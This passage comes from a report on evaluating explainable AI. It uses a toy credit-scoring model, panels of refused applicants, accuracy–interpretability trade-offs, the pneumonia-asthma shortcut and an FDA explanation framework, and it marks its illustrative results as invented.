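### Objections and replies

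Critics can cite that experiment as evidence that **lay people would choose plausible explanations over faithful ones**. Other research supports the concern. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), users cared more about whether an explanation was practical and easy to understand than about whether it was technically faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that training methods that made a model's explanations more plausible did not improve their faithfulness as consistently.

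Technical testers, rather than affected people, should judge whether an explanation is faithful. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness, unlike plausibility, can be evaluated without human judgement. Testers can run the model and measure the result that way, but someone first has to establish what the explanation claims, and applicants are the best source for that. If most of them take "high debt, missed payments" to mean that clearing the debt would be enough for approval, testers should check that claim as well as the literal one.

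Replacing the panel with an AI judge would not solve the problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images. In several versions of the test, adding an explanation raised the models' average normalised rating of wrong answers by 0.08 to 0.15. The increase was 0.20 to 0.23 when the answer and explanation formed a single response.

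**A panel may also be unrepresentative.** Of the 36 jurors in Manchester and Coventry, 32 were recruited through a job website, and people with the least time or confidence are unlikely to answer any advertisement. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* considers participation bias in assessing citizens' juries on AI. Even random selection can leave out small groups. If 5% of refused applicants are recent immigrants, a random panel of 18 has only about a 60% chance of including at least one.

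A lender can reduce this problem by reserving places for such groups and by using the eighteen-person panel only to find faults in the letter, such as a confusing sentence or a missing fact. Estimating what share of all applicants would understand the letter requires a larger test with other people.

**The organisation may consult people only for show.** Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check, an algorithm that selected welfare applications for investigation, gives this objection some support. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city used a type of model designed to be explainable. Applicants flagged by the algorithm might have to provide bank statements or accept a home visit.

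openresearch.amsterdam describes how the developers presented the model, its variables and an analysis of its bias to the Participatieraad, a council of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop using the algorithm. It considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of possible fraud, and thought that detecting a small share of irregular applications did not justify such use of personal data. The city removed variables that might discriminate, but went ahead with a pilot in 2023. The evaluation found fewer false alarms but could not establish whether the model discriminated. An outside expert then recommended ending the project, and the alderman responsible did so in November 2023.

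The explanation was clear enough for the council to identify particular variables, and the developers acted on its advice about them. But the city treated a recommendation to stop as a list of improvements. A lender should decide what power a panel has before it meets, and let it object to the model as well as to the wording of the letters. Otherwise, the panel's approval of a clear letter could make an unfair model look acceptable.

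### A procedure for the lender

The lender of the toy model could set up a panel of 18 people it refused in the past year. An independent organiser should choose them at random within groups, so the panel includes people with only high debt, people with only missed payments and people with both. The organiser should reserve places for people who found errors in their files and for groups that the lender rarely serves. Members should be paid for their time and given help with travel, childcare and language.

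Members should read the draft letters before they receive any teaching, because ordinary applicants will have had none. They write down why the lender refused the person and what the person should do next. They list their own questions before seeing a standard list. Luo and colleagues warn that people tend to judge a system fairer when it gives them a good result, so members should assess letters to invented applicants, not letters to themselves.

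The teaching can then cover how the score works, what rights applicants have, and how a letter can be convincing but false. Members should be able to enter different combinations of problems and see the scores. They should hear from the lender and from a consumer adviser, and someone independent should check the materials. The organiser should test what members have learned rather than rely on how well informed they feel. In the study by Schmude and colleagues, six people rated their understanding lower after hearing explanations, and one said the conversation had revealed how little they understood.

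The work should then be divided as follows.

| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| What does the letter seem to claim? | Panel |
| Is anything important missing? | Panel |
| Could an applicant realistically make the suggested change? | Panel |
| Are the reasons true of the model? | Technical testers |
| Would the suggested change lead to approval? | Technical testers |
| Do repeated runs give the same reasons? | Technical testers |
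| How many applicants must understand the letter? | Panel proposes a pass mark, and testers say how large a test it needs |
| Should the model use this information at all? | Panel advises, and the lender replies publicly |

Each letter should need approval from both the panel, which judges whether applicants can use it, and the testers, who check whether it is true. The panel should have the right to a public reply, with reasons, to its views on whether to use the model at all, but not a veto, because that decision also affects people who are not on the panel and may raise legal questions. A lender that creates a panel voluntarily can also abolish it, so the panel should send its findings to the regulator at the same time as to the lender.

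Members should vote anonymously, as the jurors in Manchester and Coventry did. The record should give the number of votes on each side and members' reasons in their own words. Members should check the record before publication; Van der Veer and colleagues list the lack of such a check as a limitation of their own analysis. The lender should answer minority objections as well as the majority's conclusions.

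### Applying the procedure to three letters

Suppose the lender drafts three letters to the toy applicant who has all three problems and whose score of 0.9 is well above the limit of 0.5. The panel's results are invented.

| Draft letter | Panel, before teaching | Technical testers |
|---|---|---|
| "Your credit history is too short." | 16 of 18 call it clear | False, because a longer history gives a score of 0.8 and another refusal |
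| "High debt and missed payments." | 11 of 18 think clearing the debt would be enough | True, but clearing only the debt leaves the score at 0.9 |
| "You would need to clear both your debt and your missed payments. Clearing only one would not change our decision." | 17 of 18 name a change that works | True, because clearing both lowers the score to 0.2 |

The testers block the first letter, and the panel blocks the second. If the panel had voted only on clarity, the false letter might have won. The organiser could include a letter like this in every session to check how easily members accept an empty reason. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) uses a similar control in a study of retirement benefits, giving one group "placebic" explanations.

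The third letter needs more work. Several members ask how an applicant can clear a missed payment, and how long it stays on the file after they pay. The formula records only whether there are missed payments, so the lender has to look up the rule and add the date the entry will stop counting. The lender then tests the revised letter on 200 refused applicants who have not served on the panel. If 180 of them name a change that works, the success rate among all such applicants is probably between 85% and 93%.

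Four members object to using credit history because it penalises young people and recent immigrants. The testers confirm that a short history never changes a decision, so the lender could remove this factor without changing who gets approved. If the lender wants to keep it, for example to set interest rates, it has to say so in its public reply.

Three members also want the letter to list the entries the lender relied on, because two of them had found mistakes in their own files. The other 15 think this would make the letter too long. The lender should test the question rather than let a majority vote decide it, because the three members' objection concerns people the lender may have wrongly refused. It can compare the short letter with the longer one using mock files with planted errors, as in the redress experiment described earlier.

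## Weighing explainability against correctness and robustness

Once the lender has tested its model and its letters, it has to decide from the results whether to use the model. The obvious method is to average the results. Suppose an evaluator scores two systems from 0 to 1 on each criterion.

| | Correctness | Robustness | Explainability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
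| System 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The averages are identical, but only System 2 passes if the lender requires an explainability score of at least 0.5. A score of 0.30 might mean that three in ten refused applicants can tell from their letter what would change the decision, and the model's accuracy does not help the other seven find out.

### Why explainability has no natural score

Correctness has an obvious measure, the share of decisions that are right, but an explainability score depends on how hard the evaluator makes the test. Suppose the scores above are the shares of applicants who correctly answer a question about their letter. If the evaluator asks two such questions and requires both to be answered correctly, the scores fall to 0.09 and 0.36, assuming the answers are independent. System 1 then has the higher average, at 0.65 against 0.64. If one right answer out of two is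 enough, the scores rise to 0.51 and 0.84, and System 2 has the higher average, at 0.80 against 0.79. System 1 also now passes the minimum of 0.5, although neither system has changed, so a minimum is meaningful only for a particular test.

Comparing interpretability across different kinds of model is just as difficult. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, mainly by predictive performance. An evaluator can count the terms in a linear formula or the branches of a decision tree, but Billa and colleagues saw no consistent, objective way to compare the interpretability of such different models.

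### Thresholds, weights and profiles

Minimum thresholds stop a high score on one criterion from hiding a failure on another. They suit requirements the lender must meet, such as the GDPR right to an explanation. But with a threshold of 0.5, a system that scores 0.49 fails and one that scores 0.51 passes, even though a test with 200 people cannot reliably tell them apart. Thresholds also do not rank the systems that pass, and if they are strict, no system may pass.

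A weighted score ranks every candidate and requires the evaluator to state how much each criterion counts. With equal weights, for example, a 0.1 rise in explainability offsets ten more wrong decisions per 100, so a lender that would not accept this exchange should not use those weights.

Jia, Frank and colleagues, in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, tried out a weighted score:

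score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × explanation quality

The researchers used a weighted score of accuracy and explanation quality to choose among 50 versions of an image classifier, saved at different stages of training. The classifier had to recognise kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer, and they measured explanation quality by how well its heat map matched the pixels that experts had marked as tree. They had only about 53 images to base the choice on. For five of seven types of network, the versions chosen with equal weights were more accurate on new images than those chosen by accuracy alone, though the gains were below one percentage point. Choosing by explanation quality alone gave worse results for six of the seven.

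The weighted score therefore helped modestly when there was little test data. However, it measured whether the model seemed to rely on the right parts of the input, not whether anyone understood the model.

No single set of weights will suit every use. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to take the position of an organisation choosing between more accurate and more transparent systems. Participants favoured accuracy more strongly in medicine than in hiring, finance or law, much as the citizens' jurors in Manchester and Coventry did. Describing a system by its error rate instead of its accuracy affected how trustworthy participants found it, but not their choices.

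The remaining option is to report a profile that keeps the results separate. Wang and Liu (2024), in *Analyzing the Quality Attributes of AI Vision Models in Open Repositories*, tested six image models with three kinds of image damage and five explanation methods. Their evaluation covers accuracy, robustness, computing cost, the quality of the explanations and how well the explanations survive the damage. Readers of a profile can look into any result that seems doubtful. One of the robustness measures, for example, is:

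D = the largest difference, over all x, between F_original(x) and F_damaged(x)

Here F(x) is the share of images on which the model's confidence is at most x, and a lower D counts as more robust. If the damage made a model wrong about many images but left it just as confident, D would be 0, the best possible result. A reader who saw only a combined score could not notice this. But a profile does not settle what to do, and it lets a company draw attention to its best figures.

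A lender can combine all of these methods. It can set minimums for what it owes applicants, use weights only to choose between systems that meet them, and publish the profile so that others can check the choice. It should fix the minimums and weights before it sees any results, as it should with the choice of a faithfulness measure.

### Whether explainability costs accuracy

The lender has much less to weigh if a model that people can understand is as accurate as one they cannot. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, particularly when the data is a table of meaningful features such as debt and missed payments. Rudin points out that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had a chart of the supposed trade-off that was not based on any data.

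Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team correct problems in the data and discover false assumptions. This improved the predictions significantly, a benefit that comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset does not measure.

Another example is COMPAS, a commercial system with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. Rudin reports that a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. A simple model can therefore also be more robust in practice.

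Rudin also argues that a separate explanation of a black-box model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one could replace the model. This is a good objection to explanations that try to imitate the whole model, but a weaker one to a letter that describes only what one change would do, because the lender can check this by running the model.

Interpretable models can be more flexible than a short list of rules. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, predicted deaths from pneumonia with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each feature:

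log-odds of death = constant + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + effects of a few pairs of features

Each effect can be a curve of almost any shape, and doctors can view it as a graph. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Their model reached 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. On a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it nearly matched the best black-box model (0.7833 against 0.7835).

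Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who invented LIME, make the opposing case in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They accept that interpretable models are as accurate as others in some applications, but call a restriction to such models "often a severe limitation". Their argument is strongest for images and language, where a readable formula has no meaningful features to use. The brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, unlike a feature such as high debt. Rudin agrees that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Developers do not yet have an interpretable alternative to large language models.

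A lender can sometimes divide the work between a language model and the toy formula. The language model could read an applicant's bank statements and record any missed payments, and the formula could then make the decision. Nobody would know exactly how the language model produced the record, but a loan officer could check it against the statements.

### Recent comparisons on tables of data

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compares seven generalised additive models with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets. It reports 68,500 runs and concludes that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data.

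However, black-box models have improved since then. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a new model for tabular data, includes leaderboards from October 2026. They measure improvability, the average percentage by which the best method for each dataset would reduce a given method's error. Across 51 datasets, improvability was 17.8% for a tuned XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, and only 3.3% for the newer LimiX-2. An interpretable model that matches XGBoost may therefore be well behind the best available model.

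On the 13 datasets that involved predicting a number, such as a price, the explainable boosting machine, a modern relative of Caruana's model, had an improvability of 16.4%, compared with 3.3% for TabAbax, which ranked seventh. On a dataset with exactly these values, if the explainable boosting machine had an error of 10, TabAbax would have an error of about 8.6. That loss of accuracy matters, although a lender that only approves or refuses applicants is not predicting a number.

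Classification results vary greatly between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its internal features readable. The table compares it with other models on three of the paper's seven datasets, using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights every class equally.

| Dataset | XGBoost (black box) | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
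| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |

On CR, ordinary logistic regression performs almost as well as the black-box model. On GE, it does very badly, but XNNTab comes close to the black-box model. On CO, all the interpretable models perform clearly worse than the black-box model.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) found that inspectable versions were slightly less accurate on average across 55 two-class datasets. The best black-box version was right 83.33% of the time, and the highest-ranked inspectable version 82.87%. At those rates, the inspectable version would make 46 more wrong decisions on 10,000 loan applications. If its clearer reasons led the lender to correct more than 46 wrong refusals without creating new errors, there would be fewer wrong decisions overall.

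The model is only partly inspectable, though. Users can see how much weight each past case had in a prediction, but a neural network determines which cases count as similar. A loan officer could see which past borrowers counted against an applicant without learning why. Evaluators should therefore test whether people understand a supposedly interpretable model, just as they would test a post-hoc explanation.

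A lender also cannot rely on a published ranking to choose the best interpretable method. Billa and colleagues found a fairly clear ranking for predicting numbers, with explainable boosting machines near the top, but no stable ranking for classification. The lender therefore has to test several methods on its own records and compare them with a strong black-box model to see how much performance they lose. Testing may be slow, because methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train.

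### Using explanations to find hidden faults

Explanations can also provide evidence about correctness and robustness, because a model may reach the right answer for a reason that will stop working. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at low enough risk to be treated outside hospital. One of their systems learned a readable but dangerous rule from the data, that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

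The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than those without asthma. But if a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to admit, it would have sent these patients home without the care that was protecting them.

The researchers assumed that their more accurate neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but chose logistic regression instead because they couldn't tell what other patterns in the networks needed correcting. Two decades later, the interpretable model built by Caruana and colleagues also learned the asthma pattern, and its graphs made it easy to see and remove. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana's team suspected a similar cause.

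An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The test patients came from the same records as the training patients, so those with asthma had also received intensive care. The dangerous rule made the predictions more accurate on this test, so correcting it would probably have lowered the score. A test on asthma patients who stayed at home would have exposed the fault, but doctors could not ethically withhold care to run such a test.

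A lender could face the same problem. Suppose its neural network ignores debt and refuses only people with missed payments. Of 10,000 applicants, only 100 have high debt and no missed payments. If none of them would repay, the network wrongly approves all 100, which lowers its accuracy by only one percentage point. Then other lenders start offering payment holidays, which let people in debt skip payments without a mark on their file. The group grows to 1,500 per 10,000 applicants, and the network wrongly approves 15% of all applicants.

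A robustness test might even favour this network, because it ignores debt and so gives the same score if an evaluator enters high debt by mistake. A faithful explanation would reveal the fault before conditions changed, because it would show that debt had no effect on the score, even for an applicant who owed a great deal.

Accuracy tests would find the fault without any explanation if the lender reported results for this group separately, or tested the network on records from a place where such applicants were common. Both tests require repayment records for people with high debt and no missed payments, and the lender has none if it has always refused to lend to such people. Explanations are therefore most valuable for finding faults that nobody suspected, or that can't be found using the available records. Where suitable records exist, the lender should follow up a suspicious explanation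 by testing the network's accuracy on the group concerned.

A readable model can also help check a black-box one. *GAM Changer* (2021) describes an interpretable model, trained on the same pneumonia records, that predicted a lower risk for patients over 100 than for patients 20 years younger. XGBoost and a random forest had learned the same pattern, but it was harder to detect in them. A lender that prefers a black-box model could train a readable one on the same records and look for odd patterns to test. This would not reveal faults that only the black-box model had learned. An odd pattern may also be real, and the paper recommends further causal analysis to find out how age affects the risk.

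Groth, Cochez and colleagues go further in *Explanation as Evaluation* and propose using the quality of a system's explanations as a substitute measure of its performance when nobody knows the right answers. Reviewers judge scientific work partly this way, by examining the evidence and reasoning behind a conclusion. But the qualities listed in the paper include clarity and persuasiveness, which an explanation of a wrong answer can also have. In the paper's demonstration, language models rated explanations of a prediction about a single clinical trial, so it cannot show whether better-explained predictions are more often right.

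### A framework for medical devices

Makers of medical devices increasingly want to include explanations, such as heat maps on scans. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for evaluating these explanations. All four researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, but the framework is not an official requirement.

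The example uses 150 artificial mammograms, half of which contain a lesion in a known position. A neural network looks for the lesions, and two methods produce heat maps of what influenced it. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network to measure how much each contributes, while Eigen CAM shows the main patterns in the network's internal activity. The table lists the four criteria in the order the researchers would test them.

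| Criterion | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (stability) | Lower the X-ray dose or rotate the image | Heat maps changed noticeably while the network's accuracy stayed stable |
| Plausibility | Compare the heat map with the lesion's position | Ablation CAM matched significantly better |
| Fidelity (faithfulness) | Randomise parts of the network, or remove the highlighted area | Ablation CAM was more faithful |
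| Usefulness | Have doctors do the task with and without the explanation | Not tested |

The fidelity test shows why one measurement is not enough. Both kinds of heat map changed when the researchers disturbed the network or the image. But when they removed the area Eigen CAM highlighted, the network remained about as accurate as before, which suggests the network did not depend on that area.

Lago and colleagues recommend reporting the results on a card that also describes the intended users, the task and the known limitations. The results form a profile, and they leave it to others to set and justify minimums for each application. They test usefulness last because doing so takes doctors' time, and only explanations that pass the automated tests should reach that stage.

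Testing plausibility before fidelity is a mistake if failing the first test ends the evaluation, even though saving doctors' time is a sensible goal. Lago and colleagues themselves describe a flawed classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by reading patient information in the background of the image. A faithful heat map would highlight the background and fail the plausibility test, so the evaluator would discard the explanation that revealed the flaw. Testing fidelity first avoids this, because the evaluator can interpret the two results together.

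| | Matches what experts expect | Does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Test whether it helps people | Investigate the model |
| Unfaithful | Reject the explanation, which could easily mislead | Reject the explanation |

### A sample evaluation report for the toy credit model

The lender wants to use the toy model to decide loan applications, refusing anyone who scores 0.5 or higher. A loan officer reviews every refusal before the letter goes out. The lender set the pass marks before testing. The results are invented for illustration, except the result of test 5, which follows from the formula.

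| Test, in order | Pass mark | Illustrative result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correctness for 5,000 past borrowers | 85% of decisions right | 88% (approving everyone would give 80%) | Pass |
| 2. Accuracy lost by using a simple model | At most 1 percentage point | 0.4 points less than a black-box model | Pass |
| 3. Correctness for each combination of debt and missed payments | 75% right, with at least 100 records each | High debt alone: 5 of 12 right; all others pass | Not shown |
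| 4. Robustness when 1% of debt entries are wrong | At most 1% of decisions change | 0.7%, nearly all of them wrong refusals | Pass |
| 5. Faithfulness of the letters | The stated change leads to approval for every kind of refusal | 6 of 6 | Pass |
| 6. Stability of the reasons | Same reasons when the lender repeats the run | 500 of 500 | Pass |
| 7. Usefulness to loan officers | Catch 80% of wrong refusals and overturn at most 5% of right ones | 83% and 4% (without explanations, 62% and 4%) | Pass |
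| 8. Usefulness to refused applicants | 90% name a change that works | 180 of 200 | Pass, narrowly |

The panel of refused applicants approved the letter by 15 votes to 3, and the lender is testing the longer version that the three wanted. The lender also accepts the objection to credit history and will remove that factor from the formula, which changes no decision.

The decision is to restrict the model. The lender may use it for every applicant except those with high debt and no missed payments, whose applications loan officers will decide without seeing the score. The formula treats high debt alone as seriously as high debt combined with missed payments, but the group has only 12 records, too few to show whether this is right. Errors in such a small group would also have little effect on the overall accuracy of 88%.

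To determine whether its decision should change, the lender will collect at least 100 repayment records for this group. Because officers tend to approve the applicants who look safest, it will also offer small loans to a random sample of those they refuse. If refusal would have been right for at least 75% of the random sample, the lender can release the model for everyone. If most of the sample repay, it must redesign the formula. It will repeat tests 1, 3 and 4 every year, or sooner if the share of applicants with high debt and no missed payments doubles.
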